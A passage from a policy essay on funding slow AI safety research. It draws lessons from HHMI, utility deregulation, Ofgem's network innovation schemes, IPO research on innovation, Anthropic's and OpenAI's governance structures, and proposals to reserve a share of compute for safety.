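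A professor can usually take an idea elsewhere if a funder loses interest, but a safety researcher at an AI lab may be unable to continue without the lab's compute and unreleased models. On the other hand, a lab can see much more of its researchers' work than HHMI can. Manso noted that the better an employer can observe the work itself, the less it has to rely on paying for results. A research director could simply assign people to a long project and check that they were working on it.

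### Evidence from companies

Some companies have tried parts of this approach. Manso cites Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf, who found that companies whose heads of research had more long-term incentives produced patents that were cited more often, while short-term incentives made no clear difference. Xuan Tian and Tracy Wang found that start-ups were more innovative when their venture capital investors tolerated failure. Neither result proves that the incentives caused the innovation, since companies already planning ambitious research might choose long-term pay and patient investors.

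A safety team's situation is closer to that of the conglomerate managers Amit Seru studied, who were more reluctant to back novel projects because headquarters could move their resources elsewhere if a project failed. Bank of America paid for experiments from a central fund so that a failure would not reduce a division's budget. It set aside 25 branches for testing new services and told the team in charge that 30 percent of its experiments should fail.

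In the first year only 10 percent failed. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win the bank's acceptance, and that "if we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted". Top executives considered raising the target to 40 percent. Employees may not believe a promise to tolerate failure when they still depend on the goodwill of the people who made it.

### What a lab would have to change

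HHMI's approach changes the scientist's incentives, but a safety team like OpenAI's Superalignment team may already want to explore and lack only the compute. A similar commitment in a lab would have to bind the managers who divide the budget as well as reassure the researchers.

Frequent reviews can badly damage slow projects. The safety project in the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of returning 20 units after three years. Suppose managers review it every quarter, with a 5 percent chance each time that they cancel it because it has no results yet. The project then has a 54 percent chance of surviving 12 reviews, so its average return falls from 2 units to about 1.1, below the 1.3 from scaling. The lab would recover some compute from cancelled projects but lose nearly half of the successes.

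A commitment of five or seven years may be too long in a field where a new kind of model can make a project useless. HHMI reduces this problem by funding people rather than projects, so a researcher can drop an outdated project without losing support. A lab could promise a team compute and salaries for two or three years and let it choose its own problems. The team would need enough compute to study the lab's newest models.

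The lab would also have to decide who reviews the work. Outside safety researchers would not compete for the same compute, as the lab's own managers might, but they would need access to confidential results. The NIH's record also shows that experts can judge risky work harshly. The lab could ask reviewers only for advice in the early years and have them decide about renewal at the end, which would provide the feedback that Manso's model requires without threatening anyone's funding before then.

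Finally, the lab would need to expect failures and distinguish them from idleness. If each project had a 10 percent chance of success, about 27 of 30 should fail. A team that reported only five failures would probably have chosen easier problems or described its results too generously. Reviewers could ask whether a failed project tested its idea properly and whether other researchers could learn from the result, which would be fairer than counting successes.

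No frontier lab appears to run a scheme like this for safety research. When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it moved the remaining researchers to other work, whereas an HHMI scientist who lost an appointment would have had two more years of funding.

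## Electricity companies: research spending that collapsed and was rebuilt by rule

A company under pressure can drop a promise to fund slow research. Electricity companies did something like this in the 1990s. For decades they had been monopolies that paid for research through customers' bills, but they cut research sharply when governments opened electricity markets to competition. In Britain, the regulator later let some of them charge customers for research again. Economists have compared research before and after each of these changes.

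### Research paid for through bills

In the United States, each electricity company, or utility, used to have a protected area where a state commission set its prices. The commissions let utilities recover their research spending from customers, according to *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. Utilities could also earn a fixed return on the projects a commission approved. Customers had no other supplier, so passing on the cost did not lose the utility any sales. Cohen and Sanyal (2005), in *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, called research under this system "essentially costless and riskless".

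But research brought utilities little reward. If a utility found a cheaper way to make electricity, its commission would probably make it pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. Cohen and Sanyal concluded that a regulated utility had only a weak commercial reason to do research, and might do it mainly because its commission wanted it to. In their data, utilities were more likely to do research in states with more active regulators. Even so, utilities told GAO that they spent only about 0.3 percent of their revenue on research in 1994.

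### An institute formed under threat of a tax

Utilities founded the industry's main joint laboratory, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), partly because of a threat from Congress. They had long left research to equipment manufacturers, but some of the technology they needed might not pay for itself for 30 years, which was too long for a manufacturer to wait. After a 1965 blackout across the Northeast drew public criticism, an industry study estimated that the country needed $30 billion of electricity research by the end of the century. The utilities' joint research council was then spending $7–10 million a year.

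EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) gives the institute's own account of what happened next. Shearon Harris, who led the utilities' trade association, recalled that most chief executives did not see the value of a long, coordinated programme. After putting in a million dollars, each wanted to know "how quickly am I going to get something visible". Two senators, Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings, doubted that the industry would ever do enough and proposed a federal research agency funded by a tax on every kilowatt-hour.

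In March 1972 Harris and another executive persuaded the senators to give the industry a year to set up its own institute. Harris promised to support the tax if the industry failed, and used the deadline to win over other chief executives. The state regulators' association had already backed the plan, and its support made it easier for utilities to recover their contributions through prices. EPRI opened in January 1973 with one employee, its president, Chauncey Starr. Five years later it had about 420 staff and a budget of more than $220 million. EPRI (1981) reported a budget of $270 million and 650 sponsors for 1982.

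Starr had a five-year contract and unusual freedom to run EPRI. His team planned a few large, long-range projects, but the utilities soon brought it their current technical problems. They had already spent $400 million on scrubbers, which remove pollutants from power station smoke, and wanted help making them work. EPRI tried to take on only questions that mattered to many companies, but according to Starr, the scope of its work still doubled. The utilities had protected EPRI's budget from quarterly pressures, but they pulled it towards work with quick, visible results.

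### What competition did to American research

A 1992 law encouraged competition in the wholesale electricity market. In 1996 a federal regulator required utilities to carry rivals' electricity over their lines, and states began to consider letting customers choose a supplier.

Utilities started cutting research before most customers could choose their supplier. GAO found that their research spending fell by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476 million. Of the 80 companies it contacted in 1996, 38 expected to cut further and two expected to spend more. Contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996. Twelve of the 80 companies left EPRI, and most of the others paid less.

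Cohen and Sanyal used the financial reports that about 190 utilities filed with the federal regulator between 1989 and 1997. They compared utilities in states that had at least begun to look into deregulation by 1996 with utilities elsewhere, which was possible because states deregulated at different speeds. After adjusting for differences between companies, they found that research spending fell about 18 percent further in the first group after 1992.

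Cohen and Sanyal then separated the expectation of deregulation from deregulation itself. Utilities spent less on research where deregulation looked likely, but each step towards it, such as an order to open the retail market, was associated with about a third more research spending. Utilities also spent slightly more where more customers could switch suppliers. Cohen and Sanyal suggested that uncertainty about the new rules was causing much of the decline, and that full competition might reverse some of it.

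Sanyal and Cohen's later paper, *Powering Progress* (2009), was less hopeful. It covered 1990 to 2000 and found that research spending fell by 78.6 percent after states restructured their markets. Utilities cut heavily very early, sometimes when they only expected restructuring. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then fell again when states passed the laws. Unlike in their earlier work, greater competition also reduced research.

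Some of the research may have moved instead of disappearing. In their earlier paper, Cohen and Sanyal left out the years after 1997 because some big spenders, such as Southern California Edison, had sold their power stations and moved research into affiliated companies that did not have to report it. If the later study has the same gap, its figure of 78.6 percent overstates the real fall. But the cuts GAO recorded came before 1997, and the utilities' research managers attributed them mainly to preparing for competition.

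### The kinds of research that companies cut

Deregulation changed who paid for research failures and who benefited from successes, but it did not make results harder to predict. The collapse in spending is therefore stronger evidence for the effects of competition, and of companies keeping too little of the benefit of their research, than for a bias against uncertainty.

GAO found that as utilities cut research, they also moved away from long-term and collaborative projects towards private ones that would produce results quickly. Research managers said they now judged a project by whether it was likely to help them lower prices soon. A preference for quick results could explain this shift, but so could a reluctance to help rivals, because the long-term projects were often the shared ones.

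Telephone companies showed a similar pattern. *Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2009) describes a study by Calderini and Garrone of 17 former telephone monopolies in Europe. After their markets opened, the companies took out more patents but published fewer scientific papers. Calderini and Garrone saw this as short-termism at the expense of basic research. The shift also fits the capture explanation, since a company can charge others for using a patent but not for reading a paper.

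*The effect of deregulation on environmental research by electric utilities* (Sanyal, 2007) found that deregulation also reduced American utilities' public-interest environmental research, by 40 percent between 1990 and 2001. The two studies measured the effects of reform differently, so the larger fall of 78.6 percent for all research does not show that utilities protected environmental work.

### Britain's collapse

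Britain began to break up and privatise its state-owned electricity industry in 1990. Power stations had to compete, while the companies running the wires remained monopolies under price regulation. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) found that research by the main generation and transmission companies fell after privatisation and had not recovered much by the 2000s. By then foreign companies owned most of Britain's fossil-fuel power stations, and their British subsidiaries had lost much of their ability to do research. The companies that replaced the state monopoly also almost stopped producing patentable inventions.

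Electricity companies across the European Union also cut their research spending, from about €3.8 billion in 1985 to €1.1 billion in 2004, after adjusting for inflation. Governments cut their spending by more than half, but equipment manufacturers kept theirs at around €7.9 billion.

Competition was only one of the causes. British government spending on energy research was already falling by 1980, and much of the later fall was in nuclear research. Some of these cuts may have been sensible. Jamasb and Pollitt cite an estimate that ending the nuclear building programme accounted for a third of the benefits of privatisation. In *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2005), they acknowledged that the old monopolies might have spent too much on research, but they were concerned because research spending had fallen much faster than the industry's other costs.

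Innovation continued even though the companies' research budgets collapsed. In their 2009 paper, Jamasb and Pollitt found that British patents for renewable and other non-nuclear electricity technologies rose after the reforms. Patents for wind and solar power peaked in 2011. Other companies and equipment makers had taken over much of the work, helped by subsidies for renewable electricity, which grew from less than £100 million in 2000–01 to about £2.5 billion in 2013–14. Jamasb and Pollitt still expected a lasting fall in basic research to slow progress eventually. Patents would be slow to reveal such a loss because they mostly cover work that is close to a product.

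### How Britain paid for network research again

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, limits how much the network companies can earn, usually for several years at a time. A company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review, when Ofgem can lower the limit and pass them on to customers. This encourages efficiency but discourages slow research. *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), which the consultancy Pöyry wrote with the firm Ricardo for Ofgem, reports that Ofgem had become worried that companies were looking only for quick savings. The companies argued that they might have to pay for failures themselves and would lose much of the benefit of any success at the next review.

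Suppose a company spends £10 million on a project at the start of a five-year price period. If the project succeeds, it saves £4 million a year from the end of year three. The company keeps two years of savings, and customers get the rest.

| | Company pays the full cost | Customers pay 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cost | £10 million | £1 million |
| Company's result if the project succeeds | £2 million loss | £7 million gain |
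| Company's result if the project fails | £10 million loss | £1 million loss |
| Chance of success needed to break even | Never breaks even | 12.5 percent |

The project could save customers £4 million a year for decades, but the company would reject it even if success were certain. When customers pay most of the cost, the company can accept a project that will probably fail.

Ofgem's first scheme, the Innovation Funding Incentive, began in 2005. According to Jamasb and Pollitt, its basic rule let companies that distributed electricity to homes and businesses recover up to 90 percent of their research spending from customers, within a limit of 1 percent of turnover. A company with a turnover of £300 million that spent £3 million on research could charge customers £2.7 million. These companies had been doing very little research, and they did more once the scheme began.

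The Low Carbon Networks Fund followed in 2010. Ofgem offered up to £500 million over five years for trials of new technology and ways of running the networks, about five times the previous level of annual support. Customers again paid through their bills. The companies chose the smaller projects themselves and received part of the cost. They competed once a year for funding for larger projects, and Ofgem chose the winning bids. Up to £320 million was available for these larger projects.

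Ofgem also set aside £100 million to reward companies for delivering a project well, or for learning something valuable and sharing it even if the project did not bring the expected benefits. Like Manso's exploration contract, this made it safer to try something that might fail. But Ofgem paid for what a company had learned and shared, which an outsider can judge more easily than whether the company was really exploring.

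Companies had to share what they learned, and Ofgem commissioned a public summary of the results. But Pöyry could not find enough public information about a few of the smaller projects, and recommended that companies share more with one another, especially about what had gone wrong.

### What the British money bought

By the end of 2015 Ofgem had approved about £250 million for 23 large projects and 42 small ones. Pöyry judged that the fund had raised innovation at the companies from "low" to "moderate". The benefits so far amounted to only about a third of the cost. Pöyry forecast that future net benefits could reach 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost, but it relied partly on information from companies that wanted the funding to continue.

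Ofgem put the net benefits at around £1 billion, or three times the cost, if the companies that ran the trials were the only ones to adopt the results. If companies across Britain adopted them, the benefits would be £4.8 billion to £8.1 billion. Most of the potential value therefore depended on companies using one another's results. Ofgem responded to the evaluation by telling the companies to deliver more innovation for less money.

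The companies expected much smaller savings in the near future. Lockwood (2016), in *Reviewing the benefits of the Low Carbon Networks Fund*, added up the savings forecast in the plans that five of the six company groups submitted in 2013. These groups expected new "smart" methods, including those from the trials, to save £394 million between 2015 and 2023, or 1.7 percent of their planned spending. Ofgem thought this was too low and cut the companies' allowed revenue on the assumption that they would save another £400 million.

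Lockwood gave several possible reasons for the low forecasts. Electric cars and heat pumps were spreading slowly, so the companies might not need some of the methods until later. Some trials had presumably produced the useful finding that an idea did not work. But a company that adopted a new method risked a penalty if the method made the supply less reliable. A successful trial could not remove that risk, because equipment may work in a trial and fail after years of use, as happened in the 1970s with an early plastic insulation for underground cables. The fund paid companies to test new methods but did little to protect them when they put those methods into everyday use.

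Jamasb and Pollitt also expected the sudden rise in funding to have a limited effect at first, because companies cannot build up research skills as fast as a regulator can increase their research budgets. They thought it unfair to pay for research through electricity bills, which take a larger share of income from poorer households, when many of the benefits would go to the whole country decades later. They would have preferred general taxation.

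### Relabelled work and Brazil's compulsory share

When a rule funds or requires research, a company can benefit by calling routine work research. If customers pay 90 percent of research costs, a company can classify as research a £1 million upgrade it had already planned and recover £900,000 without learning anything new.

The British trials were close enough to ordinary engineering to raise this concern. Jamasb and Pollitt wrote that the network companies were mostly testing equipment that manufacturers had developed, and that customers were in effect subsidising its use. Lockwood quotes Phil Jones, who ran one of the companies, telling a parliamentary committee in 2010, "We do not need to invent things that do not exist". Jones meant that companies had to learn how existing technology would behave on a public network, where safety is essential. Such research can be valuable, but it isn't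 the long-term basic research that suffered most when markets opened.

The evaluations are somewhat reassuring because the companies had been doing so little before the schemes began that much of the new work probably would not have happened without them. But a list of successful trials cannot show how many the companies would have run anyway. Patents are also an imperfect check, because a keyword search can overstate how much work is going on in a popular field. Jamasb and Pollitt mention research on green chemistry which found that inventors sometimes add fashionable terms to their patents.

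Brazil has gone further than Britain by making research spending compulsory. Under a law passed in 2000, most power companies must spend about 1 percent of their net revenue on research and energy efficiency. Under Britain's first scheme, 1 percent was the most a company could charge to customers, and a company with no good ideas could spend nothing.

A compulsory share protects research from managers who would rather cut it, and the amount grows with the company. Since every company has to pay, none can undercut the others by doing less research. But a company that has to spend the money even without a good project has more reason to relabel routine work as research, or to choose low-risk projects that a regulator will readily accept. The British system had the opposite weakness, because a cautious company could choose not to apply. In both systems, the regulator needs to know enough about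 the work to tell research from maintenance and to judge a slow project fairly before it has produced results.

### Which parts could work for AI labs

AI labs are not price-regulated monopolies, so no regulator can promise that customers will repay their research costs. A lab that raised its prices to pay for alignment research might lose customers to a rival. A rule that reserved a minimum share of compute for safety would take money from the lab's profits or its other work, unless a government or other outside funder paid for it.

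Competition makes it more important for such a rule to cover every lab. American utility managers saw this problem in the 1990s, when some of their rivals contributed nothing to EPRI. Several suggested a small charge on all electricity entering the grid, so that a company could not gain an advantage by refusing to pay. The gas industry already had a similar charge, but pipeline companies could pay less if competition forced them to discount their prices, so contributions could fall just when competition increased. A levy on AI labs could have the same weakness if a lab's payment depended on something it could reduce or reclassify, such as the compute it labelled as capability research.

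AI labs could share results from some safety research more easily than results from other work. British network companies serve different regions and rarely lose customers to one another, so they had little commercial reason to hide what they learned. AI labs compete, but they already publish a good deal of safety research. An outside body could pay them to publish failures too, as Ofgem could pay the network companies, but it would have to let them withhold details that would help rivals build more capable models or help someone misuse the models.

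An outside judge could also choose the projects, as Ofgem did for the larger trials. Ofgem had legal powers over the companies and years of information about their costs, and the companies could measure whether a new method saved money or prevented power cuts. A judge of AI safety research would have few of these advantages.

When electricity companies stopped doing research, equipment manufacturers could continue much of it. If an AI lab cut safety research, outside researchers could replace less of it because they lack the lab's models and compute. A lab would also have to use what its researchers found. Lockwood's figures suggest that companies may run the trials a regulator pays for and then make little use of the results. Whoever runs a safety fund might therefore need to ask each lab which findings it had applied to its latest model and why it had left out the others.

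## Stock market listing and charters that protect long-term aims

Electricity companies cut their research when competition arrived. A lab's own shareholders can also put pressure on it, because they may want profits sooner than slow research can provide them. Anthropic gained many new shareholders in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Economists have studied how an IPO changes a company's research, and whether laws that give directors more freedom from shareholders make a difference.

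### Companies that nearly went public

An IPO could help research, because it brings in money for uncertain projects and spreads the risk over many investors. It could also harm research, because managers then have to explain their plans to shareholders who can sell at any moment. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2010 that "being private is better for us right now", because Facebook wanted to take big risks on new products.

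In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Comparing the same company before and after its IPO would be misleading, because companies often go public just after a breakthrough, when their research would probably have become more ordinary anyway. After filing, a company spends a few months marketing its shares and can still call off the sale. In an earlier version of the paper, Bernstein (2011) reported that about a fifth of companies did so. The sample consisted of companies with patents that filed between 1985 and 2003, many of them in electronics, software and drugs. Of these, 1,488 went public and 323 withdrew.

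Companies with weaker prospects may be more likely to withdraw, which would distort this comparison too. To correct for this, Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq share index during the two months after each filing. When the market falls, some companies withdraw that would otherwise have gone public, and the fall is unrelated to their research. On average, the index fell 6 percent for companies that withdrew and rose 3 percent for those that went public.

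An example adapted from the 2011 paper shows how the method works. Suppose strong, middling and weak companies are equally common, and would score 3, 2 and 1 for research quality if they stayed private. Going public lowers a company's score by 1. Strong companies always go public and weak ones always withdraw, but middling companies go public only if the market rises.

| Company | Score if the market rises | Score if the market falls |
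|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 (public) | 2 (public) |
| Middling | 1 (public) | 2 (private) |
| Weak | 1 (private) | 1 (private) |

Going public lowers the research score by 1, even though public companies average 1.67 and private ones 1.33 if rises and falls are equally likely. Companies that filed before a rise average 1.33, and those that filed before a fall average 1.67. This difference of −0.33 comes entirely from the middling companies, which make up a third of the total, so dividing it by one third gives the true effect of −1.

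The method fails if market swings affect later research other than by changing whether a company goes public. Bernstein found that companies that filed to go public just before a sharp market fall closely resembled others that filed in the same year, including in their earlier patents. Market swings after a company had decided whether to go public did not predict the quality of its research.

### Weaker patents and departing inventors

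Bernstein measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field. Going public reduced this measure by about 40 percent over five years. The number of patents did not change, which suggests that companies moved towards more conventional projects. In the 2011 version of the paper, companies that went public also patented in a narrower range of technologies. Even their best patents declined in quality, so the drop was not just due to additional weak patents.

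Inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave a company that went public, and those who left had produced better patents than those who stayed. Patent quality fell by 48 percent among those who stayed. The companies also hired many new inventors, but the newcomers' patents were worse than those of the inventors who had left.

Companies that went public bought much more technology from outside. The share that acquired another company rose from 9 percent in the three years before the IPO to 66 percent afterwards, compared with a rise from 10 to 24 percent among companies that withdrew their IPOs. Over the five years after an IPO, almost a third of a company's patents came from acquisitions, and these were better than the ones it produced itself. The companies still wanted good research but often bought it after someone else had taken the risk. AI labs could buy safety start-ups in the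 same way, though there may be less to buy, because outsiders rarely have access to a lab's unreleased models.

### What changed the companies' research

Bernstein found the most support for career concerns, the explanation that managers avoided projects that could cost them their jobs. In the 2011 version, patent quality fell by 64 percent at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board. Where one person held both jobs, and so was harder to dismiss, it fell by about 20 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance. Inventors were more likely to leave only at companies where different people held the two jobs. This fits Holmström's theory of cautious managers, but the sample was small, and chief executives who chair their own boards may differ in other ways.

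Another explanation is that money from an IPO lets a company concentrate on turning existing inventions into products. Bernstein gave reasons to doubt this in Third Way's *Innovator's Dilemma*, a summary for general readers. Patent quality also fell at the largest companies, which were less short of money, at software companies, which can usually bring a product to market fairly cheaply, and even at companies that had said they were going public to pay for research. International data give the explanation some support, since companies became more profitable and expanded into more countries after going public.

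Inventors might also lose interest once they can sell their shares, or once new investors take a larger part of the profits from their ideas. Bernstein had no data on inventors' pay and could not rule this out.

These results are better evidence for a bias towards legible returns than the collapse of electricity research is. An IPO changes the audience to whom managers have to justify their projects, but it does not change how much of an invention's value the company can capture or create new rivals. However, Bernstein studied inventions that companies hoped to sell. Safety research might do worse than these inventions after an IPO, because shareholders would have less to gain from it.

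### Investors who tolerate uncertain research

Not all shareholders discourage risk. Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found more innovation at companies where institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned more of the shares. To explain this, they considered whether institutions make lazy managers work harder or make it safer for managers to take risks.

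Aghion and colleagues found that institutional ownership and competition reinforce each other. If institutions mattered because managers were lazy, they should matter less in competitive industries, where rivals already force managers to work hard. Chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits if institutions owned more of the company. A large investor has more reason than a small one to study a company's research closely, and can then tell a bad decision from bad luck. Aghion and colleagues also found that the result did not appear to come from institutions simply preferring innovative companies.

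This is consistent with Bernstein's findings, since both suggest that managers take more risks when their jobs are safer. Whether an IPO harms a lab's research may therefore depend on who buys the shares and how well they understand the work. Institutional investors may find alignment research especially hard to assess, because even specialists disagree about which results matter.

Companies that go public may also become more productive. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes marketing research in which companies introduced more innovations after an IPO, and more varieties of each, but fewer groundbreaking ones. In industries that depend on outside money, public companies tend to have better patents than similar private ones. Frontier labs depend heavily on outside money, so an IPO could give their safety researchers more compute even if it made managers more cautious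 about how to use it.

### Laws that let directors consider other people

One way to reduce pressure from shareholders is to let directors also weigh the interests of employees, customers and communities. More than half of US states passed "constituency statutes" allowing this in the 1980s and 1990s. Caroline Flammer and Aleksandra Kacperczyk used these laws as a natural experiment, which Kacperczyk described in the World Economic Forum's *Could this measure boost innovation and growth?* (2015).

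They compared changes at companies covered by a new law with changes at other companies over the same period. Suppose average citations per patent rose from 10 to 11.5 at the covered companies and from 10 to 10.8 at the others. The estimated effect would be 0.7 citations, or 7 percent. This comparison removes any trend that affected all the companies equally, but not a trend that affected only the states that passed laws.

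According to MIT News, Flammer and Kacperczyk found that companies covered by the laws produced more patents, and that citations per patent rose by at least 6.3 percent. They thought more secure employees were more willing to take risks. The laws may also have worked by protecting managers, since many states passed them to help companies resist hostile takeovers.

The benefit is small compared with the losses Bernstein found. If an IPO cut the quality of a company's patents to 60 percent of its former level, a gain of 6.3 percent would raise it only to about 64 percent. The two studies covered different companies, so the comparison is rough.

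Freedom from shareholders can also make managers less efficient. Researchers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) found that companies covered by constituency statutes generally invested too little in their workforce, especially when shareholder oversight was weak, but that the laws reduced excessive firing at companies that had been prone to it. A lab's managers could likewise use their freedom to protect slow safety research or to avoid answering for research that was going badly.

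### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 but closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

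The share price had fallen to $88.91 by the end of the second day, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the IPO and a simultaneous private share sale. A fall in the share price does not reduce that sum, which gives the company some protection from impatient investors. But Anthropic has committed to spending several times that sum on compute, so it may have to raise more.

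The IPO also let employees sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). If inventors leave mainly because they have become rich, Anthropic could lose experienced safety researchers even if its charter protects managers well.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Constituency statutes merely allow directors to consider people other than shareholders, whereas this form of company requires it. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, which excludes other people whom Anthropic's models might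 harm.

The prospectus also divides power among several groups.

| Group | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it |
| Seven co-founders | Cast 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Cannot choose the trust's directors by themselves |
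| Holders of ordinary public shares | Cast the other 49.9 percent | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Employees, through a special class of share | Vote on certain limited matters | Have no vote on general matters through these shares |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Own shares in the company's profits | Have almost no votes through these shares |

The founders' votes come from a single share that gives them no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

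The trust is supposed to consist of independent people with no financial stake in Anthropic. In October it had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look well suited to overseeing a company but not AI safety. They might struggle to judge whether a slow alignment project deserved more compute.

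Before the listing, the trustees could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant, so they had appointed only half of the sitting directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the other three directors disagreed with the trust's three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could normally break the tie.

### Whether the charter protects safety research

None of these powers sets a minimum budget for safety research. Directors have to balance several interests, but they could defend almost any division of Anthropic's compute as reasonable. A director who thought the company could do more good by staying ahead of its rivals might even cut safety research's share to serve the public benefit.

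The arrangement can protect managers who want to fund slow research. Two people familiar with the plans told The Information that the extra votes were partly meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Public shareholders cannot remove Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, against the founders' wishes. Both are therefore probably much safer than most chief executives in Bernstein's sample, although they would look exposed by Bernstein's test because the chief executive does not also chair the board. The trust's directors could still dismiss Dario Amodei, but a fall in profits alone would not oblige them to.

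Protecting founders has not generally been bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may accept unequal voting rights only at companies that already look exceptional, so this does not show that those rights improved returns.

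Founders who do not have to answer to shareholders can also neglect safety. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the arrangement could protect long-term research but concentrates authority in a few people. The founders still have strong reasons to care about the share price. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the second day's closing price, though each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Anthropic also needs a high share price to raise money and attract staff, and no charter can stop a rival from releasing a better model.

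Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the same price. The fund could pay for a great deal of safety research outside the company, but it would not give Anthropic's own researchers any compute unless the company agreed to provide it.

Any effect of the IPO will take time to appear. In Bernstein's data, companies that went public did not differ clearly from those that withdrew their offerings until the second year after filing. Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety research dates from July 2026, before the listing. If the company publishes comparable figures in 2028, outsiders could see whether the share has changed, but they would have trouble separating the effect of the IPO from the effects of other changes in AI.

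### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI has a simpler structure. Since a reorganisation completed in October 2025, a non-profit foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, which is stricter than Anthropic's requirement to balance interests.

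These powers do not reserve compute for safety research either. Blocking a dangerous model is much easier than getting managers to fund research that might have made it safe. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI when the Superalignment team ran short of compute, and when that board dismissed Sam Altman, it could not prevent his return.

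## Proposals to reserve a share of compute for safety

Neither Anthropic's charter nor OpenAI's foundation guarantees safety researchers any compute. A safety floor would do so directly, through a rule or pledge that reserves a minimum share of a lab's compute or budget for safety research. Managers could still prefer projects with predictable returns, but they could not cut safety research below the minimum to make room for them.

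### Four proposals

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety research. The minimum for customers closes a loophole found in Gan's earlier model of racing labs, where a rule that raised safety's share led the labs to move compute from customers to capability research.

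Dean and Larsen's November 2026 plan, published with the AI Futures Project, would limit capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. The table shows how their example lab might change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Research that does little or nothing for capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |

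(Most of the rest sits idle.)

Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Even so, if all non-capability research were about safety, safety's share of research compute would rise from about 6 percent to 37 percent, slightly more than Bengio and colleagues wanted. But a limit on capability research does not guarantee this, because the lab could leave safety research at 4 percent and give everything else to customers.

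Dean and Larsen roughly estimated that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They thought this was probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use the year to agree on stronger rules. They published quickly and were not very confident in any single detail.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a commitment that is easier to achieve. Labs would commit to giving safety a quarter of their compute by the time a model scores 205 on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. According to a forecast that ptd cites, an AI that outperforms top human experts might score about 210.

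The 25 percent comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often takes at least 20 to 30 percent of construction costs. To choose the score, ptd compared the worst nuclear disaster, which cost about $700 billion, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost $3–6 billion, and assumed that AI becomes twice as dangerous with every five points. Going from 169 to 205 would then multiply the danger by about 150, raising the possible damage to $440–880 billion. As ptd admits, the assumption about danger is inaccurate. The nuclear comparison is also loose, because a power station's safety budget goes mostly to equipment that engineers know how to build, while a lab's would go to research that might fail.

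The proposals set shares of different totals. In Dean and Larsen's example, all research takes up 68 percent of the lab's compute before the change, so a third of research compute would be about 23 percent of the lab's total, close to ptd's 25 percent. Anthropic's reported 6 percent of research compute is far below either.

No frontier lab or legislature appears to have adopted any of these proposals. OpenAI's 2023 pledge came closest, but it covered a shrinking share of the company's compute.

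### What a larger share might achieve

Gan models a single lab whose regulator decides how it divides its compute. As in the model of racing labs, capability research starts with 50 percent and safety research with 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers. At full speed, AI again takes 18 months to advance from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is safety's share of compute, the speed of learning is

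½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

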